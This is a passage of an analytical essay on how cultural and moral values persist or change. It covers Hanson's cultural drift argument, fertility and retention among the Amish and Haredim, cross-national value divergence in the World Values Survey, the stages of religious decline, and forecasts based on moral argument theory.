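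Names and marriages show which group people felt they belonged to, but little about their other values. A couple who gave their son a German name such as Otto may have shared their neighbours' views on divorce, work and obedience. Identity can also protect a few visible markers while the rest of the group's culture changes, much as the Irish kept a distinct identity after most of them had come to speak English.

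Modernization seldom provokes people as openly as a ban does. A law against the German language gave German Americans a grievance and an opponent, while a farmer's son who spoke English to get a better job in Cincinnati had nobody to defy. If that difference matters, group identity should protect values better against governments that try to suppress them than against an economy that rewards people for giving them up.

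## The view that selection between groups decides in the end

A group can keep all its values and still disappear. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, kept a rule of celibacy that left them dependent on converts, and they have almost died out. Some researchers therefore ask which groups survive, grow and keep their children as members. On this evolutionary view, a value lasts if the people who hold it belong to such a group, even if the value hinders modern work or protects against dangers that no longer exist.

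### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson has built a theory of modern history on this idea, which he explains in the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. He distinguishes between things people can change on their own and norms that a whole society enforces. An employee who dislikes the company's rules on paperwork can't simply ignore them, so a bad rule may last until the company loses out to a rival with a better one. Hanson thinks that laws and moral norms about marriage, children and death likewise improve only through selection among whole cultures, as some grow and others die out.

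In Hanson's account, this process still worked well in 1700. The world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, mostly self-sufficient and close to starvation. If one of them adopted a harmful marriage custom, it shrank and its neighbours absorbed it.

Nation states then forced peasants to share a language, a religion and a market, which left perhaps two hundred cultures. Hanson argues that the world's elites have merged into a single culture in the last century. Selection has also weakened, because rich, healthy and peaceful societies rarely die out, however bad their norms are.

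Meanwhile, the world is changing much faster. The economy used to double about once in a thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty, so norms have about a fiftieth of the time to adapt. Since about 1900, youth movements and activists have also set out to remake culture, and Hanson thinks they choose their causes for reasons that have little to do with whether a society will last.

Hanson calls the result cultural drift, in which shared values keep changing but selection no longer corrects the harmful changes. He sees low fertility as the clearest symptom. He expects population, the economy and innovation to decline in turn, until fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) replace today's dominant culture. He cites the early Christians as a precedent. By his account, they took over the Roman Empire by doubling in number every 20 years for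 three centuries.

### Objections to the premises

The claim that shared norms improve only when cultures die out is too strong, because cultures can also learn from one another. Japan rebuilt its laws and schools after 1868 partly by studying foreign ones, and the villagers of Peri, on the island of Manus, adopted European customs within a generation. Ivan makes a similar point about companies: a finance department may learn more from finance departments at other companies than from the engineers in the same building.

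Hanson accepts that societies can copy a successful example. He notes that only Iran allows payment for donated organs, but that other countries might follow if the policy worked well enough. His argument therefore depends on whether people copy norms that help a society last, and they often don't. Poorer countries tend to imitate rich ones, where people have few children, so a norm can spread around the world without helping the people who adopt it survive.

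It is also doubtful that the cultures of 1700 were well adapted. Hanson offers no measurements, and a village could survive bad customs if it had good soil or weak neighbours. In Nunn's model, most people can keep following a harmful tradition for generations after conditions change. Hanson himself says nation states unified their markets to pay for bigger armies, which suggests that the peasant cultures lost a contest between groups. Ivan recalls that when Hanson put this theory to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, Henrich replied that civilizations always collapse. If so, selection did not keep earlier civilizations well adapted either.

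The loss of variety is hard to measure because someone has to decide which differences count. Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have diverged since 1981, which seems to contradict Hanson. In *World Value Drift*, he calls the finding "mildly good news" but considers the remaining variety far too low, without saying how much would be enough.

In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, Hanson himself lists nine other possible causes of falling fertility, including contraception, pensions, long education, crowded cities and relatives who live too far away to help with children. Any of these could reduce births even if selection among cultures were as strong as ever. Hanson replies that selection would once have corrected the problem sooner. He asked five AI language models how much sooner, and their middle estimate was a factor of about 5.5. He concludes that a correction that once took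 50 years would now take 275. That figure is a guess, and it concerns only how long low fertility will last, while pensions and contraception better explain why it began.

Even if Hanson is right, selection may not have failed. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working normally. Hanson replied that people who value their culture have reason to prevent its replacement, as admirers of Roman culture once did. This is a good reason to worry about the outcome, but he thereby concedes that selection between groups still operates.

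The predicted end of innovation is uncertain too. In a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Ivan quotes the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the relevant economics.

### Large families and American opinion

The narrower claim that differences in family size change a society's values is much easier to test. *Differential fertility makes society more conservative on family values* (Vogl and Freese, 2020) used General Social Survey interviews with 12,017 American adults from 2004 to 2018 to compare the number of siblings people had with their views on same-sex marriage and on legal abortion for any reason. With each additional sibling, opposition to abortion was 2.6 percentage points higher and opposition to same-sex marriage was 2.3 points higher.

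Large families contribute more people to the next generation. If one couple raises five children who oppose abortion and another raises one child who accepts it, the families are evenly split, but five-sixths of the children are opposed. To remove this effect, Vogl and Freese weighted each person by one divided by the number of children in the family they grew up in, so that every family counted equally.

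| Opposed to | Actual share | Share if every family counted equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion for any reason | 57% | 53% |
| Same-sex marriage | 41% | 38% |

In 2018, 54.8 million American adults over 25 opposed same-sex marriage. Vogl and Freese estimate that the number would have been 46.9 million without the effect of family size.

But between 2004 and 2018, opposition to same-sex marriage fell 33 points, from 58% to 25%. A generation of differences in family size had added only three or four points. Opposition fell about as much among people from big families as among people from small ones, though people from big families made up a growing share of the remaining opponents. Selection of this strength can help sustain a conservative minority, but it was far too weak to stop majority opinion from changing.

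Selection also favours only some conservative values. Views on taxes, guns and immigration had weaker links with family size, and some of the links were in the opposite direction. Differences in religion and education accounted for 70% to 87% of the link between family size and views on abortion and same-sex marriage. Large families may mainly pass on religious commitment, and views about abortion and marriage may follow from it. The estimates also assume that people from large families would hold the same opinions if all families were the same size.

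The pattern also appears outside the United States. PsyPost's *Demographic differences in fertility linked to generational shifts in the political landscape* describes a study of older Europeans in which conservatives had more children and grandchildren than liberals in most of the countries surveyed.

### How many children have to stay

A group with large families gains little if the children leave. Suppose that 2% of a population belongs to a group that has enough children to double in each generation, while everyone else shrinks to 0.8 of their previous number. If a fraction *r* of the group's children stay, and we ignore where the leavers go, the odds that a person belongs to the group are multiplied in each generation by

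2r / 0.8.

If 90% stay, the odds grow by a factor of 2.25 each generation, and the group makes up about a third of the population after four generations. If 50% stay, the factor is 1.25, and the group reaches about 5%. If fewer than 40% stay, its share falls despite the large families.

The leavers do go somewhere, of course. If they join the rest of the population and have as few children as their new neighbours, the group's share after four generations is slightly lower, at 32% or 4%. The effect is much larger in the long run. If all the rates stay the same and no outsiders join, the group's share eventually settles at

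(2r − 0.8) / 1.2,

as long as *r* is above 0.4. This is 83% if nine in ten children stay and 17% if half do. To become a majority, the group has to keep more than 70% of its children. With 50% retention it stays the same size for ever, and almost everyone outside it is eventually descended from people who left.

Ivan objects that a low-fertility society might survive indefinitely by attracting the children of more fertile groups, much as European cities once depended on migrants from the countryside. Hanson replies that people leave strict religious groups because a large, rich civilization attracts them, and that it will attract fewer as it shrinks. In the calculation, *r* would then rise, and the strict group would grow faster.

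Halving the number of children has the same effect on the odds as halving the share who stay. But large families alone do not preserve a group's values, because children who leave may add to the number of people who reject those values.

### The Amish and the Haredim

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who mostly avoid cars and other modern technology, numbered about 178,000 in 2000, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025). By June 2026 there were 421,200, according to the college's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026). Hardly any of this growth comes from converts. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults.

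The Amish have kept more of their children in the group as the society around them has modernized. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* cites a case study in which the percentage who stayed rose from the upper 70s in the 1930s to 90 in 2000. Prosperity outside a group evidently doesn't always draw more of its children away.

Hanson expects the Amish to dominate the world in another couple of centuries if they keep doubling every 20 years. But two centuries at that pace would bring them to about 430 million, or roughly 5% of the present world population. They grew by only 2.5% in the latest year, and at that rate there would be 58 million of them by then. A single year's estimate may be misleading, but small differences in growth matter a great deal over such a long period.

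The Haredim are a larger and better-documented example. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, count 1.31 million in Israel, or 12.9% of the population. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million. Regev and Miletzky estimate that the Haredi population would grow by 3.85% a year if nobody left or joined, and that it grows by 3.45% with both included. This lengthens its doubling time from about 18 years to 20.

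The three main Haredi streams differ in family size and retention. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimates how many people aged 20 to 64 had left each stream by 2017. Combining these figures with Regev and Miletzky's fertility rates gives a rough estimate of how many children per woman remain Haredi.

| Stream | Births per woman | Left the Haredim | Children who stay |
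| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hasidic | 7.0 | 5.4% | 6.6 |
| Lithuanian | 6.6 | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| Sephardi | 5.3 | 26.4% | 3.9 |

Hasidic women have about a third more children than Sephardi women, but about 70% more children who stay. The comparison is approximate because the people who had left by 2017 grew up in earlier decades. Even the Sephardi figure is well above the 2.3 births per woman among other Israeli Jews.

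Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that 12.5% of people born between 1997 and 2001 and raised as Haredim no longer identify as such, up from about 7.5% in several older cohorts. But the rate was around 13% among those born between 1957 and 1961, before the community became more closed in the 1970s. Those who leave also keep many of their values. Two-thirds still call themselves religious or traditional-religious, and only 18% are secular.

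Haredi families are also getting smaller. Cahaner and Malach report that fertility fell from 7.5 births per woman in 2003–05 to 6.5 in 2021–23. The Taub Center's *Israel 2025* (2025) projects that women now in their twenties will have 4.3 children on average. If 13.5% of those children leave, as Regev and Miletzky estimate for young Haredim today, about 3.7 per woman will stay. The group would still outgrow its neighbours, but more slowly than past forecasts implied. Regev and Miletzky now expect the Haredim to make up 18% to 23% of Israel's population in 2065, compared with 32% in an earlier official projection.

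Regev and Miletzky link the smaller families to the cost of living, women's employment and their more demanding careers. The share of Haredi women with jobs has risen from just over half in 2002 to 81%, and 69% of Haredim now use the internet, up from 28% in 2008. High retention preserves a group's values only if the children who stay still hold them, and these Haredim have changed how they live, and perhaps some of what they value, without leaving the group.

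## Are national values growing more alike?

If modern life puts the same pressures on every society, national values should grow more alike as countries industrialize, build schools and get rich. The security view implies this after a delay of decades, and the adaptation account implies it for values that interfere with modern work. Huntington and Eisenstadt expected the differences to last, because each society fits modern life to its own traditions. If a value distinguishes a group from others, contact with outsiders might even strengthen it. National values could also change in the same direction but stay different, as Inglehart and Baker suggested when they mapped the world's cultural zones in 2000.

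### Forty questions in 76 countries

Jackson and Medvedev carried out the broadest test, using the answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 questions about values in the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. They put all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For each question, they averaged the answers within each country and took the standard deviation of the national averages, which they call value variation. For example, three countries with averages of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have a value variation of 0.1. If their averages change to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the value variation doubles to 0.2.

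*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) reports that countries moved apart on 27 of 40 survey questions. Between the first wave and the last, variation between countries rose 28% across all 40 questions. It rose 141% for the acceptance of homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of teaching children obedience. Countries diverged faster on questions more closely related to emancipative values (correlation of 0.54). How closely a question was related to religion and tradition made no clear difference.

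The percentages depend on which countries took part. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses includes 11 countries from the first wave and 52 from the seventh, and adding more varied countries can raise value variation even if nobody's values change. They therefore also measured how far each of 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s stood from the world median. The average distance grew between the 1990s and the 2000s but not afterward. The divergence is well supported, but its size is less certain, and it had slowed long before 2022.

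Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, as the security view would predict. In Europe, richer countries' values were further from the world median than those of poorer countries, but in Asia and Africa wealth had no clear effect. Neighbouring countries grew more alike even as the world as a whole diverged. The standardized link between the geographic distance separating two countries and the difference in their values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh.

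### Why a gap can widen

Values vary more between countries if some countries change first and the others follow later, if countries move in opposite directions, or if some change and the others never do. These possibilities have very different implications, but they can look the same in forty years of data.

The odds that a Briton thought homosexuality justifiable grew by about 6.7% a year between 1981 and 2022. If they kept growing at that rate and another country followed exactly the same path 30 years behind, there would be a large but temporary gap between the two countries' views.

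| Year | Britain | Later country | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 2022 | 66% | 22% | 44 |
| 2052 | 93% | 66% | 27 |
| 2082 | 99% | 93% | 6 |

A researcher whose data ended in 2022 would report that the gap had more than quadrupled, although both countries were moving toward the same endpoint. If opinion changes faster once tolerance looks like the majority view, as Inglehart proposed, the temporary gap could be even larger.

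The growing difference between Australia and Pakistan is harder to explain by a delay. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis wanted children to learn obedience. In the latest surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The first figures come from different decades, because Pakistan joined the survey only in the 1990s. Pakistan's rise may not last, since British support for obedience also rose before peaking in 1998. Both countries became more accepting of divorce, but Australia's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74 and Pakistan's only from 0.10 to 0.15.

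Jackson and Medvedev also compare Canada with Hong Kong, where income per head rose similarly, from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap grew by half. They suggest that growing wealth may have led some non-Western countries to reaffirm their own traditions, as Huntington predicted. But many adults in Hong Kong grew up when the city was much poorer than Canada, so the security view would not predict equal values yet.

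### Europe's new divide

In Europe, some countries seem to have moved in opposite directions. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) used surveys from 46 European and former Soviet countries between 1989 and 2014 to score each country's emancipative values from 0 to 100. Around the end of the Cold War, a country's side of the Iron Curtain predicted its score poorly. Russia scored about the same as Belgium, Belarus scored higher than France and Italy, and Poland scored lower than Turkey.

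Scores then rose in every EU country except Finland and Greece. They fell in Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia, which now form the Eurasian Economic Union. On average, countries that had joined the EU or the Schengen Area, or were candidates for EU membership, gained 0.38 points a year, while the Eurasian members lost 0.28. At that rate, the gap between the two groups grows by 13 points in 20 years. Controlling for development and for each country's starting score reduces the difference in yearly change from 0.66 to 0.40 points.

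Akaliyski and Welzel doubt that hardship explains the decline, because by their figures output per head in Russia and Turkey more than quadrupled between 1990 and 2011. They argue that people had come to associate emancipative values with the West. Governments that wanted to distance their countries from the West presented sexual freedom in particular as foreign, while countries that hoped to join the EU had a reason to accept it. If they are right, a value can lose support even in a growing economy because people associate it with a rival group.

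The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In a 2008 poll of ten former Soviet countries, none had a majority in favour of joining the EU, but that does not show that political loyalties changed people's values. The Eurasian Economic Union began only in 2015, after the last of the surveys, so membership cannot have caused the earlier decline. Religious heritage did not determine the outcome either. Muslim-majority Albania, an EU candidate, became considerably more emancipative, and Orthodox Bulgaria, Moldova and Montenegro also moved closer to Western Europe in their values.

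### Have the other countries started to move?

Welzel (2021) argues in *Why the Future Is Democratic* that emancipative values are rising in every cultural zone as younger generations replace older ones, though faster in some zones than in others. That is what should happen if the countries that lag behind are only late to change.

Surveys do not go back far enough to show this directly, so Welzel estimates the past from the age groups in recent surveys. Swedes born in 1960 turned 35 in 1995, so their average score in a 2010 survey stands in for all Swedes in 1995. Because people also tend to become slightly more emancipative over time, Welzel lowers the scores of people who turned 35 long ago. The whole procedure comes down to

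score in the year they turned 35 = score today × (1 − (age − 35) / 300),

where "age" is their age at the time of the survey.

Roberto Foa, Yascha Mounk and Andrew Klassen object in *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022) that the actual surveys show no such rise outside countries that were already democratic. They list 29 countries that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, did not consider free in 1995. The countries' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.35 in the first survey after 1990 to 0.36 in the latest, at least 15 years later. In Bangladesh the score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, but Welzel's estimates for the country rise.

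The formula largely supports their criticism. If 65-year-olds and 35-year-olds give identical answers today, the formula estimates that the country's score was 10% lower 30 years ago than it is now. It shows a decline over that period only if the younger group scores more than 10% lower than the older one. Foa and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call the thesis of rising values "unfalsifiable by design", but the method is strongly biased towards finding a rise.

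Welzel's main check on the estimates is their 0.95 correlation with 446 real survey scores. This is limited evidence that they track change within countries, because most of the variation in those scores is between countries. Estimates that always put Sweden far above Pakistan will match the surveys closely even if they show Pakistan moving in the wrong direction.

In a reply, *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2022) maintain that a global generational shift is under way. In their appendix, averages have risen since 1990 in both democracies and autocracies, though more steeply in democracies. The two sides disagree partly because they classify countries differently. Welzel and colleagues count any country with genuinely competitive elections as a democracy, while Foa and colleagues require a "free" rating, which India and Brazil lacked in 1995.

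Countries also moved in different directions behind the average that Foa and colleagues report. Of the 29 scores, 19 rose and eight fell. Colombia gained 0.14, Brazil 0.09 and Vietnam 0.07, while China lost 0.02 despite its enormous economic growth. The table omits Taiwan, Hong Kong, Croatia and Albania, which Foa and colleagues place in the same group elsewhere. Including them might have raised the average. The table also casts some doubt on the opposite movements in Europe, since Russia's latest score was slightly higher than its first and Belarus's was unchanged.

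The surveys therefore provide little evidence that emancipative values have risen in every region, although some countries outside the West have clearly begun to change. Where the young are more emancipative than the old but the national average has stayed flat, something must be offsetting the effect of younger generations replacing older ones. People may become less emancipative as they age, or political events may have made every generation less so.

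### Other measures and newer studies

The answer also depends on which values researchers compare. Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, followed 18 countries from 1995–98 to 2010–14. The countries diverged on homosexuality, abortion, divorce and suicide, but they converged on the qualities parents want in children. The distance between them hardly changed on the importance of family, work, religion, friends and leisure.

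Kaasa and Minkov, like Jackson and Medvedev, find that countries have grown further apart on sexual morality, but their findings on upbringing differ. Kaasa and Minkov report that countries became more alike as parents turned from obedience towards independence, whereas Jackson and Medvedev found obedience to be one of the most divisive questions. The two studies cover different periods, and with only 18 countries, one or two unusual cases can change the result.

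*Global Increases in Individualism*, which covers 78 countries over 51 years, found that individualism had risen in most of them but that large differences between countries remained. National values can evidently move in the same direction without becoming alike.

Talhelm suggests that modernization might enlarge old differences because money and technology give people more choices, which they use in ways that suit the values they already hold. One of Talhelm's examples is the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility, which rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong but fell from 53% to 47% in Canada. However, the gap between the two shrank from 34 points to five, so they became more alike on this measure.

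In China, rice farming required villagers to share irrigation and labour, and provinces with a history of it tend to be more collectivist than wheat-growing ones. Talhelm reports that the correlation between rice farming and a census measure of collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the rice provinces' economies grew slightly faster. But China has only about thirty provinces, so chance could account for the increase. The measure also relies on living arrangements, such as how many people live alone or with three generations under one roof. Talhelm expects these to converge, because they depend heavily on money, and expects attitudes to diverge, so the Chinese figures fit his theory less well than they first seem to.

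Education may eventually make countries' values more alike. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study of nearly 270,000 people in which those with more schooling held values closer to Western ones. If schooling causes the difference, its spread should narrow the gap between countries. But people who already hold such values may also choose to study longer.

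No study has yet repeated Jackson and Medvedev's test with new global data, although the Greek research organization diaNEOsis has published 2025 results for Greece in *World Values Survey* (2026). Talhelm's figure of 28% comes from the same surveys that Jackson and Medvedev used.

### How to recognize a late follower

The gap may narrow simply because opinion in the leading countries has little room left to move, so a narrowing gap would not prove that the other countries were following. The British example shows that a wide gap may not last.

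A better test is to compare people who grew up under similar conditions, even if decades apart. Researchers could compare the first Western Europeans who had secure childhoods with South Koreans, Taiwanese and Singaporeans whose childhoods were equally secure, measuring both groups at the same age. If the East Asians accept divorce and homosexuality about as widely as those Europeans did, their countries are probably following the same path later. If acceptance levels off well below the European figures in one secure generation after another, inherited cultural differences are outlasting development.

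Researchers would have to define "secure" beforehand, for instance by child mortality and the risk of poverty in old age, and decide how long to wait. If South Korea does change in the 2030s, as the security view implies, it might change faster than Europe did, because young Koreans can already see same-sex marriage working in other countries, which no European could in 1981. The test is not yet possible in Pakistan or Nigeria, because hardly anyone there has grown up with that kind of security.

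## In what order do religious and moral commitments weaken?

Countries whose values have diverged may still be giving up the same commitments in the same order, but at different times. The best evidence for such an order concerns religion. In *The three stages of religious decline around the world*, Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues (2025) argue that younger generations first attend worship less often, then attach less importance to religion, and only later stop identifying with one.

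### Worship, importance, affiliation

The British social scientist David Voas compared the decline of religion to the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates. In this account, countries start to secularize at different times but then follow a similar path for about 200 years. Adults seldom lose their faith, but each generation is less religious than the one before.

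Stolz and colleagues looked for stages in this process using Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 111 countries between 2008 and 2023. In each country, they compared adults under 40 with older adults on whether they attended services weekly, called religion very important, and identified with any religion. In very religious countries, the two age groups differed mainly in attendance. In moderately religious countries, they differed on all three measures, and in the least religious countries, they differed mainly in whether they identified with a religion.

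*How religion declines around the world* (Hackett, 2025) contrasts Senegal with Denmark. In Senegal, 78% of older adults attend worship weekly, compared with 64% of younger ones, but nearly everyone of any age is Muslim and considers religion very important. In Denmark, few people of any age attend or consider religion important, but 79% of older adults still identify with a religion, compared with 53% of younger ones.

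The pattern reappeared in 58 countries from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. Stolz and colleagues also followed 17 countries that had taken part at least five times. Because the surveys cover only forty years, the researchers had to assume that every country secularizes at the same speed. On that assumption, the whole process takes about 250 years. The data fit this model loosely, especially for affiliation, and South Africa became more religious on all three measures.

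The sequence therefore rests largely on comparing countries at one moment and assuming that religious countries such as Senegal will come to resemble secular ones such as Denmark. European history gives it some independent support, since attendance at services there began to fall in the nineteenth century and affiliation started falling only in the 1960s.

The order also depends on how demanding the survey questions are. Suppose that 75% of a country's people attend weekly and 99% claim a religion, and that the odds of both halve in every generation. In the first generation, attendance falls from 75% to 60% and affiliation from 99% to 98%. In the sixth, attendance falls from 9% to 4% and affiliation from 76% to 61%. Surveys would show Senegal's pattern at the start and Denmark's at the end, even though both commitments had weakened at the same steady rate. Weekly worship is a strict standard,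 and asking whether people ever attend might put worship later in the sequence. Stolz and colleagues report that their results hold with other ways of measuring religiosity. On their scale of national secularity, however, importance follows attendance fairly closely (a distance of 0.38 among younger adults), while affiliation comes much later (a further 0.96).

Muslim-majority countries show only the early steps, and Hackett says it is unclear whether they will go further or stay as they are for a long time. Post-communist countries with Orthodox or Muslim majorities, such as Russia and Georgia, do not fit the sequence at all. Age groups there differ little in how religious they are, and in some of these countries the young are more religious. Stolz and colleagues suggest that communist governments suppressed religion and a nationalist revival followed, but they proposed this after seeing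 the results. In Israel, the high fertility of religious Jews has kept the young about as religious as their elders.

Stolz and colleagues describe the spread of Pentecostal Christianity and the Islamic resurgence since the 1970s as temporary parts of a longer decline. This makes the theory harder to refute, because someone who expects the decline to take 250 years can call almost any revival temporary.

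### Why costly practice might go first

The proposed explanation is that people first give up whatever burdens them most. Weekly worship takes far more time and energy than calling oneself a Catholic. Stolz and colleagues expect people to justify each step as they take it. Someone who stops attending can say that religion still matters to them, and someone for whom it no longer matters can say that they belong by tradition. Denmark fits this explanation less well, because members of its national church pay a church tax, and many apparently find it easier to keep paying than to leave.

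The effort religious practice takes does not fully explain why attendance falls before the importance people give religion does. Stolz and colleagues also point to credibility-enhancing displays, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's term for actions that would make little sense unless a person meant what they said. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* gives the example of solar panels, which people are more likely to install if those who recommend them have panels on their own roofs. Similarly, a mother who praises God but stays at home on Sundays gives her children little reason to believe her. They grow up thinking religion matters less, and their own children may see no point in identifying with a religion.

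Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, analyzed survey data from 43 countries or regions on 8,900 people born between 1971 and 1981. People were more likely to believe in God if their parents had attended services weekly or if many older adults in their country took an active part in religious life. Parents' example mattered more where the example set by the surrounding society was less clear.

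These people were remembering their childhoods, and believers may remember more churchgoing than there was. *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God* (Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja, 2026) avoids this problem by using a study that interviewed American teenagers and their parents in 2002–03 and re-interviewed the teenagers until they were 23 to 28. Among 2,832 young people from Christian backgrounds who believed in God at the start, 5% of those from poorer homes had stopped believing by the last interview, compared with 11% of those from richer homes. This modestly supports Inglehart's view that secure childhoods weaken religion. The young people's own education made little or no difference.

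How often parents attended services predicted their children's later belief more strongly than the parents' income did. Lang and colleagues warn that they designed the study to test income and did not control for everything that might explain the link with attendance. For example, devout parents may also teach their children more about religion.

### The American pause

The United States is in the middle of the sequence, so attendance, the importance people place on religion, and affiliation should all be falling. The share of Americans with a religion dropped by 13 percentage points between 2010 and 2020, according to Hackett, but has barely moved since. Christianity Daily's *7 in 10 Americans Identify With a Religion* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 71% in 2020 and 70% in 2026. National Catholic Reporter reports that the shares who pray daily (46%), call religion important (43%) and attend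 services at least monthly (34%) have also been steady.

Cohort replacement alone should have lowered religious affiliation by about three points since 2020, but it fell by only one. This estimate assumes that adults are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 78, so that newcomers replace a tenth of them in six years, and that 85% of the people they replace had a religion. Only 55% of young adults claim one, according to Baptist Standard's *Decline of religion remains stalled, but no revival yet* (2025). The two-point gap is small enough that sampling error could account for much of it.

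The same calculation makes the previous decade look more unusual. Generational replacement would have lowered affiliation by about five points in ten years, so most of the 13-point drop must have come from adults who gave up their religion. Voas's account does not easily explain so many adults leaving. The recent pause may mean only that adults have stopped leaving, or that about as many now join or return as leave.

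Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World* reports that the share of Americans who call religion an important part of their daily life fell from 66% in 2015 to 49% in 2025. Since 2007, the share who say this has fallen by more than 15 points within a ten-year period in only 14 of more than 160 countries. But Americans were just as divided on the question in 2024, and much of the fall may therefore have happened by then.

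Reports of a revival rest mainly on the youngest adults. Among Americans born between 2004 and 2008, 41% attend services at least monthly, compared with 33% of all adults and 27% of those born between 2000 and 2003, according to Religion Unplugged's *US Religious Attendance Holds Steady, With Mixed Results For Young Adults* (2026). Yet the youngest adults do not stand out for daily prayer, affiliation or the importance they give to religion. The sequence implies the reverse, that attendance, as the most demanding practice, should be the weakest among the young.

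It is too early to draw firm conclusions about religion among the youngest adults. Catholic Standard's *Pew: Religion 'stable' in US* (2026) notes that people aged 18 to 22 are no more religious than people of that age were in 2014, and significantly less religious than in 2007. This age group is also hard to survey, and the samples are small. Earlier groups of Americans sometimes entered adulthood fairly religious and then drifted away, perhaps because some had still been attending services with their parents. In *Religion Remains Stable in the U.S., With Mixed Signals for Young Adults*, Cooperman (2026) reports no clear evidence that any birth cohort has become more religious in recent years.

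### Opinions that are easier to defend

People can change their view of divorce without giving up any practice, so how much a commitment demands is a less obvious guide to how moral opinions change. Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling propose instead that opinions spread when they are easier to defend. In 2019 Strimling and co-authors reported that this idea accounted for past trends in American opinion. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues then tested it on 94 societies in *Global directions of change in moral norms* (2025).

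Moral argument theory divides arguments into two types. Almost everyone responds to "individualizing" arguments, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty. "Binding" arguments, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity, persuade mainly moral conservatives. An opinion has an argument advantage if individualizing arguments support it better than they support the opposite view. Moral liberals gradually adopt that opinion because few arguments against it persuade them. Conservatives respond equally to both sides, but they hear that opinion more often as more liberals adopt it.

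In the model, *l* and *c* are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the favoured opinion, *p* is its share of the whole population, and *q* is the proportion of people who are liberals. The size of the argument advantage is *a*, from 0 to 1, and *k* sets the overall speed. In each period,

change among liberals = k[a × l(1 − p) − (1 − q)(l − c)]

change among conservatives = kq(l − c).

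Suppose that half the population is liberal, that half of each group holds the opinion, and that a = 0.5 and k = 0.1. Liberal support first rises from 50% to 51.25%, while conservative support stays at 50%. In the next period conservative support rises by 0.06 percentage points, and it keeps rising as long as liberal support is higher. Opinion can shift this way without any other change in society and without younger generations replacing older ones. This fits the evidence in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* that American opinion has moved too fast for differences between generations to explain.

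Strimling and colleagues measured the advantage by asking 965 people in the United States and Greece how well various arguments could support each side of 33 issues. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical ratings. The researchers compared the ratings with changes in opinion in international surveys since the 1980s. The correlation was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how fast opinions changed. The table gives some examples, with the survey's log-odds converted into percentages.

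| Opinion | Argument advantage | Change in odds per decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality can be justified | +0.57 | +90% |
| Immigrants should have the same rights | +0.47 | −21% |
| Divorce can be justified | +0.44 | +43% |
| Sex before marriage can be justified | +0.35 | +25% |
| Taking soft drugs can be justified | +0.23 | +70% |
| Adultery can be justified | +0.07 | −22% |
| Parents may beat their children | −0.28 | +15% |
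| People should follow traditional gender roles | −0.45 | −32% |

The theory fails most clearly on immigrants' rights. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about practical consequences, which the theory leaves out. Support for beating children also moved in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, though only 35 countries had data on it.

The raters judged the arguments after most of these changes had happened. People may now find it easy to think of fairness arguments for accepting homosexuality because that view has been gaining support for forty years. Forecasts are a better test because nobody can adjust the ratings to fit opinions that pollsters haven't measured yet.

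### How accurate are the forecasts?

Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) forecast changes in 102 American opinions up to 2030 in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. They started from the 2018 General Social Survey, or an earlier one where necessary, and could check 60 of the forecasts against the 2021 survey.

The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of the opinions, compared with about 50% for guessing and 60% for extending past trends. The sizes of the changes were much harder to predict. The forecasts had a root-mean-square error of 5.4 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change.

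The pandemic forced the survey to replace interviews at home with online questionnaires, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The murder of George Floyd and the attack on the Capitol shifted opinion about the police, racism and the free speech of people who advocate a military coup. Without the 14 questions linked to these events, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change for 76% of opinions and explained 39% of the variation in the changes, compared with 13% when those questions were included. But the researchers decided to exclude them only after seeing the results.

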